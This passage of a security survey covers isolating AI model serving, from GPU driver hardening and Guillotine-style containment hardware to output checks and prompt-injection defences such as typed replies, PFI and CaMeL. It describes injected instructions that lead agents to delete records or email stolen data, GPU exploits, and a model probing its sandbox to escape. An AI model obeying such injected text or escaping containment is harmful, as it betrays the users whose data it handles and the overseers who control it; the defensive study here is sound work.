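A barrier around the whole serving program doesn't protect one part of it from another. Ahad and colleagues designed FreePart to separate the parts of programs that use frameworks such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and OpenCV, an image-processing library. One of their examples is a program that grades scanned multiple-choice tests. A student could submit an image that exploits a flaw in OpenCV's image loader. The attack changes where the program looks for answers on the page, so it grades every student's test wrongly.

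FreePart analyses a framework's code and observes test runs to sort its functions by whether they load, process, display or store data. Each of these four groups runs in its own process, and the main program runs in a fifth. When the main program calls one of the framework's functions, FreePart intercepts the call and sends it to the right process. The grading program's image loader then no longer shares memory with the positions of the answers, so the student can't change them.

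Each process also has its own allowlist of system calls. For OpenCV, the process that loads data may use 43 calls, and the one that processes it may use 22. Neither may write to a file or send data over a network, which makes it hard for an attacker to get stolen data out. Some functions need a dangerous call only the first time they run, so FreePart runs each function once and then blocks those calls. The hospital would similarly use a made-up letter before dropping its startup privileges.

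Ahad and colleagues tested FreePart on 23 programs with attacks that used 18 known flaws. FreePart contained all the attacks and slowed the programs by 3.68% on average. This is good evidence for separating the code that reads complicated files, since most of the flaws were in OpenCV. The test is less informative about language models, because its TensorFlow flaws could only crash a program and most of the 23 programs processed images. With FreePart, an intruder can still tamper with anything in the process they have taken over, and it doesn't address backdoors.

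The slowdown depends mainly on how much data passes between processes. FreePart copies data straight from one framework process to the next, and only when the second process needs it. Without this method, the average slowdown was 9.7%. Splitting functions into more groups can also slow a program. In one program, going from four groups to five made the average overhead 1.4 times as high, because some of the divisions separated two drawing functions that repeatedly worked on the same image.

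The hospital's division between the forwarding program and the module adds little overhead by this standard, since only 15 MB of letters cross it each day and every reply is a single code. Putting each layer of the model in its own process would not be worthwhile, because the layers would have to exchange thousands of numbers for every token, and an intruder in any one could still influence the final code. If the letters arrived as scanned images, however, the hospital should convert them to text in a separate process, because image decoders have so many flaws.

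### On-device models in Firefox and Chrome

Web browsers have a harder problem than the hospital because any website can send them data. Firefox and Chrome both now run some AI models on the user's computer and have a dedicated process for them.

Mozilla's *Architecture* describes Firefox's original inference process, which is intended to have only the privileges that inference requires. The browser's main process downloads the model files, and the inference process opens the stored copies. The inference process also contains a JavaScript engine, because some of its libraries need one.

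Firefox's newer process, which Mozilla covers separately in *HWInference*, runs only native code. It handles speech recognition and, when a setting is on, text generation with llama.cpp. Its sandbox resembles the one for Firefox's graphics process but blocks access to the display and fonts. The main process opens the model file and passes the open file to this process, as OpenSSH's monitor does with a terminal. A website requesting speech recognition can specify only a language. Firefox then finds the model in a list built into the browser and asks the user before downloading it, so even a website that has taken over its own process can't choose which file Firefox loads.

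Firefox can run two copies of this process, one for websites and one for the browser's own features. The second may hold text from every page those features use. If a malicious website took over the first copy, it wouldn't find that text in memory, but it might find another site's audio, because all websites share that copy. Mozilla notes that Firefox could separate websites further by giving each site its own copy.

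Firefox also stops restarting either copy after a certain number of crashes in a row. A failed attack often crashes the program, so every automatic restart gives the attacker another try. Suppose each try has a one-in-eight chance of success, roughly the odds after the vLLM address leak described earlier. The attacker would succeed about 93% of the time with 20 tries, but only 41% with four. Synacktiv's server restarts automatically after a failure, and so does FreePart unless its user turns this off. The hospital should set a limit, though an attacker could then shut the module down by deliberately crashing it a few times.

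Chrome's developers apply their ordinary security rules to models. The rule of 2 lets code have at most two of three risky properties: untrusted input, high privileges, and a programming language that doesn't prevent memory errors. Software that runs models is usually written in such a language. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* therefore requires a sandbox for any model that processes complex untrusted data, such as images or audio. It exempts models that only split text into tokens before inference. The hospital's module might qualify, but the hospital shouldn't rely on the exemption, because vLLM and llama.cpp do far more than split text.

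A comment in the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the model sandbox as equivalent to the one for the graphics process. The model sandbox is meant for trustworthy models that may receive untrustworthy inputs, so its designers weren't mainly concerned with backdoors. They still keep its permissions specific. Chromium's *ondevice*, a record of one change to the code, describes a library that needed to check which processor cores were available. The developers let the model process read the one file with that information, but didn't give the graphics process the same permission.

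As of version 128, released in 2024, Chrome ran the model process without a sandbox on Android and on versions of Linux other than ChromeOS, according to Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*. Later versions may differ.

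## Restricting the hardware the module can reach

The barriers around Synacktiv's server all depend on the Linux kernel. Giving a module access to a GPU exposes much more of that kernel to attack, because the module must be able to send requests to the GPU's driver, a large program that runs inside the kernel.

### From the process to the GPU

Serving software uses a GPU through a library, such as Nvidia's CUDA, which runs in the same process and has the same privileges. The library opens a device file, which represents the GPU, and sends requests through it to the driver. The driver reserves memory on the GPU for each process, sets up the page tables that determine which parts of GPU memory the process can reach, and passes the work to the GPU.

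Because the driver runs in the kernel, an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can gain control of the whole machine. The driver also has a lot of code to attack. The main part of Nvidia's driver took up about 16 MB of kernel memory on Synacktiv's server.

A system-call filter can't narrow this access very far. Programs send most driver requests through a single system call, ioctl, and put the details in a block of memory that the filter can't read. The hospital can easily block its module from using the GPU at all, but it can't easily restrict the module to only multiplying matrices.

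The GPU also has direct memory access, so it can read and write the computer's main memory without going through the CPU. Someone who controlled the GPU could use this to change the kernel. Most servers can prevent that with an IOMMU, hardware that limits each device to the memory the kernel has assigned to it. But the GPU and its driver exchange messages through main memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU access the part they use.

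### Synacktiv's smaller driver

Senges looked for parts of Nvidia's driver that inference could do without. Linux loads the driver as several separate components.

| Component | Purpose | Needed for inference |
|---|---|---|
| nvidia | Basic access to the GPU | Yes |
| nvidia_uvm | Sharing memory between the CPU and GPU | Only with CUDA |
| nvidia_modeset | Controlling displays | No |
| nvidia_drm | Connecting the GPU to Linux's graphics system | No |
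| nvidia_peermem | Letting certain network adapters use GPU memory directly | No |

The last three were easy to remove. The difficult one was nvidia_uvm, which moves data between main memory and GPU memory when a program needs more than the GPU can hold. Synacktiv didn't need this because its 96 GB card could hold the model and four users' caches once it reduced each user's limit from 131,072 tokens to 126,000. llama.cpp also doesn't share memory this way unless the operator enables it. But CUDA still requires the component. When Senges stopped Linux from loading new components, CUDA tried to load nvidia_uvm itself and then failed to start.

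Senges was worried about nvidia_uvm because all the GPUs in a machine share it. Each GPU has its own device file, so Synacktiv could give each team access to only one GPU. But every program using CUDA also needs the nvidia-uvm device, and a flaw there might expose the data on all the GPUs. The default permissions made this worse by letting any account on the machine open the devices. The driver has a setting that restricts them, but it had no effect on nvidia-uvm, so Senges wrote a small service to correct that file's permissions whenever it appeared.

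A better solution was to replace CUDA with Vulkan, a standard for graphics and computation that llama.cpp supports and that works with GPUs from many manufacturers. Vulkan doesn't need nvidia_uvm, so Synacktiv could block that component completely.

Using Vulkan instead of CUDA slowed the model only slightly. Senges tested prompts of 2,048 to 131,072 tokens and found that CUDA processed them 2.03–9.45% faster than Vulkan. Vulkan generated 217.36 tokens per second and CUDA generated 217.70, a 0.16% difference that is smaller than the variation between CUDA runs. If the hospital's 5,000 daily prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, CUDA would read them in just under ten minutes at the speeds measured for the shortest prompts, and Vulkan would take less than a minute longer.

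The GPUs still share the main driver component and a control device, nvidiactl. Programs use nvidiactl to list the GPUs and start a session on one of them. It can't run calculations or read GPU memory, and it doesn't let a program use a GPU whose device file is blocked. But its code is closely tied to the code for the individual GPUs, so a single flaw could affect both. The Vulkan library, whose source code Nvidia doesn't publish, is less of a concern because it runs inside the container.

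### How GPU isolation has failed

*LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, January 2024) described a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. Trail of Bits used this to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user, even when the two users' programs ran in separate containers. On one AMD card, each question to a model with 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 MB.

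Most of the model's weights were too large to steal this way, but the leaked fragments were enough to identify the model, which anyone could download. The attacker then only had to capture the 4 kB of numbers entering the final layer and repeat the last calculation. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers had replaced llama.cpp's multiplication code with a more typical version. Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs were unaffected, and some of the other manufacturers have released fixes. The attack also requires the attacker and victim to share a GPU, so giving each module its own GPU would prevent it.

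Software that connects containers to GPUs has also had flaws. Nvidia's Container Toolkit runs a privileged program on the host when a container starts. *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw that could give a malicious container image access to the host's files. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, warned that an attacker could use it to take over the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (2025) describes another flaw, in which the privileged program accepted settings from the container image, including one that could make it load an attacker's code.

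Both attacks begin with a malicious image, so they threaten cloud services that run their customers' containers more than a hospital that builds its own. Synacktiv used CDI, a method of connecting GPUs. The 2024 flaw didn't affect CDI, but the 2025 flaw did in older versions of the toolkit. Nvidia has fixed both flaws, but Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine.

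A more recent attack justifies Senges's concern about nvidia_uvm. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring ones. They used it to change a bit in a GPU page table, which let an ordinary GPU program read and alter all of the GPU's memory. By changing one instruction in a mathematical library stored in that memory, they cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

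The attackers then used the GPU to attack the rest of the computer. The IOMMU limited the GPU to the driver's memory, but the driver used numbers from that memory without checking them. One false number made the driver overwrite part of the kernel, which gave the attackers full control of the machine. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver failed to check data from the GPU. They recommend that the driver treat all such data as untrusted.

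They demonstrated their attack on one type of card, the RTX A6000, with error correction switched off. Error correction makes changed bits harder to exploit, but it can slow this type of card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Two cloud providers left it off by default. The attack needs the memory sharing that nvidia_uvm provides, so Synacktiv's configuration would have blocked it. Senges removed that component because the server didn't need it, without pointing to a particular attack.

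The IOMMU is still worth having because GeForge, a related attack mentioned in heise online's *GPUBreach*, could take over the machine only when the IOMMU was off.

An intruder in the hospital's serving software could try an attack like Lin's, because the intruder could run new programs on the GPU. A backdoor in the weights normally wouldn't let an attacker do this, because the weights are only numbers used by programs the serving software has already selected.

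### Sharing a GPU, passing it to a virtual machine or doing without

The hospital has four main ways to give its module enough computing power.

| Arrangement | Isolation | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU per module | No other module's data on the GPU, but the driver runs in the host's kernel | Full | A whole card, about €9,000 for Synacktiv's |
| Part of a GPU | Separate memory and computing units, but the same chip and driver | A fraction of the card's | Several modules split the price |
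| GPU in a virtual machine | The driver runs in the virtual machine's kernel | Somewhat slower, according to Senges | A whole card and more administration |
| CPU only | No GPU or GPU driver to attack | Slowest | No card |

Dividing a GPU into hardware partitions separates modules better than running their programs side by side on an undivided GPU. Lin and colleagues' attack works on an undivided GPU, but they don't know whether it works across the partitions of Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature. Partitioning can't protect against every driver flaw, because all the partitions use the same driver.

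In the third arrangement, called passthrough, the host gives a whole GPU to a virtual machine. An attacker who exploited the driver would presumably take over the virtual machine's kernel but still have to escape to the host. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a working example, in which the model's server had its own virtual machine and GPU while the agent using it ran in a separate container.

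Passthrough weakens the virtual machine's boundary, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which reports experiments with self-spreading AI agents in virtual machines and says that cloud providers avoid passthrough for untrusted work. A virtual machine with a GPU is exposed to more hardware than one without, though it may still be safer than a container. The researchers relied on the IOMMU to control the GPU's memory access and made sure that no other device shared the GPU's IOMMU group.

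Running the model on the CPU removes the GPU problem, if the CPU is fast enough. A typical language model does about two calculations per weight for each token it reads, so a model with 8 billion weights would need about 16 trillion calculations to read a 1,000-token prompt. A server that did one trillion per second would take 16 seconds. That is almost the whole 17-second gap between letters, so letters would queue whenever several arrived together. A model with 4 billion weights would take eight seconds, leaving about half the gap free.

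The hospital should therefore test a small model on the CPU first. A very small model might need to see more of each letter, which would undo some of the benefit. If only a larger model is accurate enough, the next best choice is a dedicated GPU passed to a virtual machine, because the hospital can tolerate some loss of speed.

### Confidential inference

A hospital that rents its server may also worry about the company operating the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model so that the operator can't read the customer's data or copy the weights. This setup also hides the data from the model's owner and the weights from the customer.

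The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware protects from all other software, including the operating system's kernel. The hardware also signs a statement identifying the program inside. A key server checks this statement before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and the hospital's software can check it before sending a letter. Some GPUs have their own protected environment and can receive encrypted data. An operator can also attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's protected environment, but the data then travels between them unencrypted.

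Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware and its signing keys, the program inside the environment, and whoever controls the key server. They can check the program by reading its source code, building it themselves and comparing the result with the published version. This works only if building the same source code always produces an identical file.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker may control everything outside the protected environment. Their design therefore protects the module from its host, whereas least privilege mainly has to limit what a compromised module can do to the host. An intruder who gets into the serving software is inside the environment and can read every letter, because the model needs the letters unencrypted. The design restricts the program to one channel for communicating with the host, but an ordinary sandbox could do the same. The protected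 environment also makes an intrusion harder to investigate, since the host's monitoring tools can't inspect it.

*FlexServe* (2026) applies the same kind of protection to phones, keeping a model's weights and conversations safe from a compromised operating system. In data centres, according to *From Models to Services*, confidential mode on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs slows most language-model requests by less than 7%, and larger models hardly at all. However, a customer of a hosted AI service can't switch this mode on or check that it is working unless the provider allows it.

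An earlier system, Slalom, hid the data from the GPU itself. Much of a model's work is multiplying an input matrix X by a weight matrix W. Slalom's protected program adds random numbers R to the input and sends X + R to the GPU, which returns (X + R)W. The program then subtracts RW, which it calculated in advance, to get XW.

Slalom can also check the answer with little computation, using Freivalds' algorithm. After getting a result Y from the GPU's answer, the program chooses a random vector s and compares Ys with X(Ws). The two are equal if Y = XW and very probably differ otherwise. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to repeat the calculation by the ordinary method. However, the program needs new random numbers R for each input, and calculating RW takes as much work as calculating XW, although Slalom can do that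 work before the input arrives.

Homomorphic encryption, which Papernot suggested in 2018, would go further by hiding the letters from the serving software as well as the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it wasn't yet practical at the scale and speed AI inference requires. Even if it were, a backdoor would still work, because the model would perform the same calculation on the encrypted letter and could choose the wrong department.

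### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new hardware for containing AI models far more dangerous than the hospital's. The paper addresses the risk that a model will study its own sandbox to find a way out. In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest and the software supervising it can run on the same processor cores. Both leave traces in shared caches, and the guest may be able to learn about its supervisor from those traces.

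Guillotine gives the model and the supervisor separate cores and memory, with no wiring from the model's cores to the supervisor's memory. The supervisor can pause the model, inspect or change its memory, and stop it from creating new program code.

The model's cores can't directly operate other devices, including GPUs. To use one, the model writes a request in a shared area of memory and signals a supervisor core, which examines the request and operates the device itself. The model can make requests only through "ports", each of which gives access to one device. These ports are capabilities, like the tickets Hardy favoured. The hardware also limits how often the model can signal, so that it can't overwhelm the supervisor.

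If something goes wrong, Guillotine can tighten its restrictions in stages:

1. Standard: the model works normally through its ports.
2. Probation: the supervisor limits its inputs or outputs, or records more of what it does.
3. Severed: the supervisor closes every port but keeps the model running for inspection.
4. Offline: the system cuts the power and disconnects the cables.
5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so that people have to replace them before the model can run again.
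6. Immolation: the system destroys the hardware, for example by fire or flooding.

The restrictions are deliberately easier to tighten than to relax. Any three of the seven administrators can move the system to a stricter stage, but moving it to a looser one takes five. The supervising software can tighten restrictions without their approval but can't loosen them. If it loses contact with the administrators' console, the system goes offline.

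Mickens and colleagues presented this as a workshop proposal, with no prototype or measurements. It is unclear how much sending every GPU request through the supervisor would slow the model down. If producing one token took 300 requests and the supervisor added ten microseconds to each, it would add three milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds that Synacktiv's server already needs per token. Grouping requests would reduce the delay, but the supervisor would then have to examine more complicated requests. The proposal also relies on a detector to recognise misbehaviour, but only outlines how one might work.

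Engineers have built simpler systems on a similar principle, without Guillotine's special processors. These systems keep a faulty model away from the critical controls. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), designers of autonomous machines typically run learned components and safety-critical ones on different computers. Others use separate virtual machines on one computer. One group used seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, to separate trusted and untrusted software in drones.

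### Network cards, sensors and actuators

The hospital can apply the same idea to every other device. Its module needs no camera, microphone or network card, and the surest way to withhold them is to use a computer without them, because a software flaw can't turn on hardware that isn't there. A software rule that blocks the microphone depends on the operating system to enforce it, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can switch the rule off.

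Removing a device also eliminates the need for its driver and cuts off any unexpected connections to other hardware. For example, nvidia_peermem lets some network adapters read GPU memory directly, and a rule that blocks ordinary network connections may not cover that route. Devices can be dangerous even with an IOMMU switched on. In Thunderclap, an earlier project cited by Lin and colleagues, malicious peripherals took control of computers despite this protection.

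Some modules need a sensor's data but don't need access to the sensor itself. If the hospital adds a module that transcribes dictated letters, a separate program can record the doctor and pass on the finished recording. A compromised transcription module could then misuse that recording but couldn't listen to the next conversation in the room.

Actuators, the parts that move or switch things, need even more care. A module that recommends doses shouldn't be wired to the infusion pump. A separate controller should operate the pump and [check each command](#) before acting on it.

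The hospital could run the referral module on a computer with no network card and connect it to the forwarding program's computer by a serial cable. At a common speed of 115,200 bits per second, the cable carries about 11.5 kB per second, so a 3 kB letter takes about a quarter of a second and the day's 15 MB of letters would take about 22 minutes. Even if the forwarding program failed to check the replies, a compromised module could send at most 1 GB a day, compared with about a terabyte over a 100-megabit network connection.

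This only works if the computer has no other way to communicate. Many servers have a small management processor that has its own network port and stays on when the main computer is off. Laptops usually have built-in wireless. Somebody could also plug in a new device, which is why Mickens and colleagues want people to inspect the hardware for additions as well as tampering. The hospital would have to install updates by hand, but a model with fixed weights and no network connection should need few.

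## Limiting what the module's outputs can cause

A module on an isolated computer with no network card can still harm a patient, because a program or a person acts on its answers. If the hospital's module returns the wrong code for a suspected cancer, the forwarding program puts the letter in the wrong queue, using permissions the module doesn't have. The module's authority therefore depends on which programs and people use its output and what they are permitted to do.

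### From one bad reply to a deleted waiting list

If the hospital dropped the 16 codes and let the module write the department's name as ordinary text, a compromised module could reply with "cardiology" followed by an instruction to delete the waiting list. The result would depend on where the reply goes.

- **A database.** If the forwarding program pastes the reply into a database command, a quotation mark in the reply can end the department's name early. The database then treats the rest as a new command and deletes the list, if the program's account has permission to delete records.
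- **A shell, the program that runs typed commands.** A semicolon can have the same effect. The reply can then do anything that the shell's account can do, such as erasing the letters or opening a network connection.
- **A person.** A clerk who reads "Cardiology. The waiting list is out of date, please delete it" might do so. The clerk may be suspicious, which a shell never is, but probably has more permissions.

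The module's own permissions are the same in all three cases. To limit the damage, the hospital also has to restrict whatever uses the reply, for example by giving the forwarding program a database account that can only add letters to queues.

Even a module that nobody has tampered with can produce such a reply, because a referral letter can contain instructions that the model follows. This is called prompt injection. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends trusting a model's output no more than its least trustworthy input, which for the hospital is a letter from a stranger.

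### What each kind of output check can catch

The table lists four kinds of reply, from the most restricted to the least.

| Reply | What a check can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from a fixed list | Anything not on the list | The wrong choice |
| A number within a range | Text and impossible values | A plausible but wrong number |
| Text that programs only store or display | Commands to a database or shell | False statements and instructions to the reader |
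| Text that a program executes | Actions that the sandbox blocks | Anything else the program has permission to do |

When the module must reply with one of 16 fixed codes, the forwarding program should compare the reply with its own list and send its own copy of the matching code, without passing on anything the module wrote.

If the hospital also wants to know how soon to see the patient, it can accept a whole number of days from 1 to 90. Limiting the range protects secrecy as well as safety, because a number of unlimited length could encode an entire letter. The program can also compare fields, and reject a code for the children's clinic if the patient is 70. But it can't detect that the module wrote 60 days when the letter called for six.

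Text needs more care. A program can send text to a database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. When displaying text, the program should not load links or images, because fetching an image can send data to whoever runs the server. These precautions fail if something later treats the text as instructions. NCC Group warns that if a model has received untrusted data and a second model reads its output, the second should be trusted no more than the first.

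Executing the module's output is the most dangerous option. A filter that searches for harmful commands is a poor defence because there are many ways to write the same command. Offering the module a few fixed operations is safer.

### Typed replies between two models

Some systems protect one model from another by restricting the types of data that can pass between them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent in two. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't take actions that matter, while a privileged model chooses the actions but never sees the text. The quarantined model can pass on only numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a sentence, so they can't contain an instruction. The design also limits how many values the quarantined model can send, since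 a long list of numbers could spell out a message.

They tested this on three agents.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

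The shopping agent's quarantined model gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, and the privileged model saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. The meetings agent's quarantined model chose from preset time slots. These short answers contained everything the privileged model needed. For the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model could give the type of bug and the files and line numbers to look at, but it couldn't pass on the explanation in the bug report. That explanation often matters, so the agent fixed far fewer bugs.

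The attack rates count only injected instructions. Jacob and colleagues accept that an attacker can still make the quarantined model pass on false information.

### Valid but wrong answers

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows how a false answer of the right type can cause harm. The agent in the paper sees web pages with the reviews and comments blanked out. To learn what a comment says, it asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer. None of the injected instructions the researchers tried took control of the agent. But if the agent has to pick one of several items, an attacker who wrote one of them can make the quarantined model answer "yes, this is the right one", and the agent then acts on the wrong item. The researchers suggest asking about all the items in parallel and treating more than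 one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

The hospital has the same problem with its codes, and the best it can do is catch wrong ones quickly and make them easy to correct. Suppose a clerk checks 100 of the 5,000 letters each day, chosen at random. If the module misroutes 50 letters a day, the clerk has about a 64% chance of finding at least one on the first day and over 99% within five days. If it misroutes only two a day, the daily chance is about 4%. Random checks therefore reveal widespread errors but do little to protect a few targeted patients. To help protect those patients, the hospital could add a simple rule that sends any letter mentioning cancer to a clerk if the module chose a department with a long waiting list.

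The hospital should also limit what a code can trigger. A code should place the letter in a queue and do nothing hard to reverse, such as rejecting the referral. If every department can return a misdirected letter on the day it arrives, most mistakes will delay the patient by a day.

### Tool calls as added privileges

An agent's output can include tool calls, in which the model names a function and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding software runs the function. Pirch and colleagues compare tools to system calls, with the model as an untrusted user and the surrounding software as the kernel. Each new tool therefore gives the model a new privilege, even if the model's sandbox stays the same.

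Two tools can also be more dangerous together than apart. Instructions hidden in a letter could trick a module into searching patient records, and if the module also has an email tool, it could send what it finds to the attacker. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt, which makes this kind of attack easier.

NCC Group recommends keeping the values in a tool call away from the model wherever possible. The forwarding program tracks which patient a letter is about, so it can supply the patient number itself. The module could then request that patient's record but not anyone else's. Each call should also run with the permissions of the person the agent is working for, not a more powerful shared account. Before an agent changes anything, that person should confirm the change with a button the agent can't press.

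*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built at Amazon in which a tool can't reach a file or the network without a token for it. These tokens are much like Hardy's capabilities. An injected instruction can change what the model asks for but not which tokens it has. The agent can take an action without asking if the system can undo it or a token limits its reach in advance. For other actions, a second model with no tools discusses the request with the agent. If they can't find a safer way to do the work, a person decides. A step that reads private source code in a container has no network access, and neither do later steps in the same plan.

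### Tracking where information came from

How dangerous an email tool is depends on what the email contains. Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data, and software outside the model checks the label before every tool call. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive data is, so that it doesn't reach the wrong people. Integrity labels record how trustworthy data is, so that unreliable data doesn't influence important actions.

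In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. When a model combines data with labels (R₁, t₁) and (R₂, t₂), the result gets the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

Only people who may read both sources can read a result that combines them, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted source. For example, suppose hospital staff and the family doctor may read a patient's record, which is trusted. Hospital staff and an outside clinic may read the clinic's letter, which is untrusted. A summary of both is untrusted, and only hospital staff may read it. If a compromised module tries to email the summary to the clinic, the software blocks the email.

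Before the call, the software has to calculate a label that also covers whatever the call itself will read. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company in one step. A check of the agent's current label would let the email through, because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet.

Labels can make an agent useless because they get stricter as the agent reads more. The software can't determine which inputs influenced a model's answer, so it usually assumes that all of them did. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to relax a label. Endorsement lets untrusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification releases restricted data. Either can let an attack through if the person or rule approving it is wrong.

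When APPA blocks a call, it lists the permitted ways to continue. Someone can approve that one call, or an approved tool can remove the sensitive parts. The agent can also have a temporary copy of itself read untrusted data and return only an answer in a fixed format. Protected agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks in different tests, and none of the attacks in 1,320 runs succeeded. The researchers note that a hijacked copy could still return a false answer in the right format.

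### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, combine two separate models with tracking. Their system, PFI, works like this:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and calls a tool, such as a web search.
2. PFI stores any untrusted result and shows the privileged model only a placeholder, such as #DATA0.
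3. If the privileged model needs something from the result, it asks a quarantined model, whose answer also comes back as a placeholder.
4. The privileged model can put a placeholder in a later tool call, and PFI substitutes the real data when the tool runs.
5. PFI warns the user before untrusted data enters a privileged action or the final answer, and before the privileged model treats it as instructions.

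For example, if a user asks for a news summary by email and one of the articles contains a phishing link, PFI shows the user where the text came from before sending the email.

The researchers tested PFI with four models from 2024 on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. The second benchmark, based on AgentBench, has tasks that use operating-system commands. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded in 39–81% of AgentDojo tasks and 95–100% of operating-system tasks, while no attacks succeeded on either benchmark when the agents used PFI.

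That zero overstates PFI's protection, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI warned the user. A user who approved the phishing email would still send it. PFI gave an average of 1.49 warnings per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call. Even at the lower rate, users may stop reading the warnings.

PFI also made the agents less capable. In the main comparison, they completed 62% of AgentDojo tasks with PFI, down from 81% without it, and 68% of operating-system tasks, down from 89%. The researchers examined 108 tasks that only the unprotected agents completed. In about three quarters of them, the privileged model had misused a placeholder or sent the quarantined model a poor query. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes. AgentDojo tasks took 63% longer with PFI and cost 88% more, and operating-system tasks took about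 three times as long.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also separates a privileged model from a quarantined one, but the privileged model has to plan the whole task in advance. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL fixes a flaw in a design Willison proposed in 2023.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. In Willison's design, the privileged model never receives the notes, so instructions hidden in them can't change its plan. But the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and the hidden instructions can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker. Checking that the output is a valid email address wouldn't prevent this, because the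 attacker's address is valid too.

CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the notes. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. It applies a policy before each tool call. Here the policy might allow the email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise ask the user. An ordinary sandbox can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits an email full of stolen data.

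*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of the tasks. It has been less useful in later tests. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), new attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an unprotected agent and 2.5% of the time against CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while a defence called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90%. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably had only about 40 cases.

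Separating the models can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. One agent read the applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers had set no policies on tool calls, and a policy on recipients might have stopped that email.

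Their solution is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. Across five models tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL, and never with the new method. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without protection, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

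On a separate set of industrial tasks, individual copies of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to handle planning in advance better, but the loss is still substantial.

Planning is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan has to cover everything that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having it write plans with many branches. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

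An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. For instance, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it and open a malicious website. Policies are little help here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

Writing and maintaining CaMeL's policies is also a burden. Willison worries that users who see too many requests for approval will start to accept them all. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes verifying the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies only at each tool call.

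### The Simplex architecture for machines

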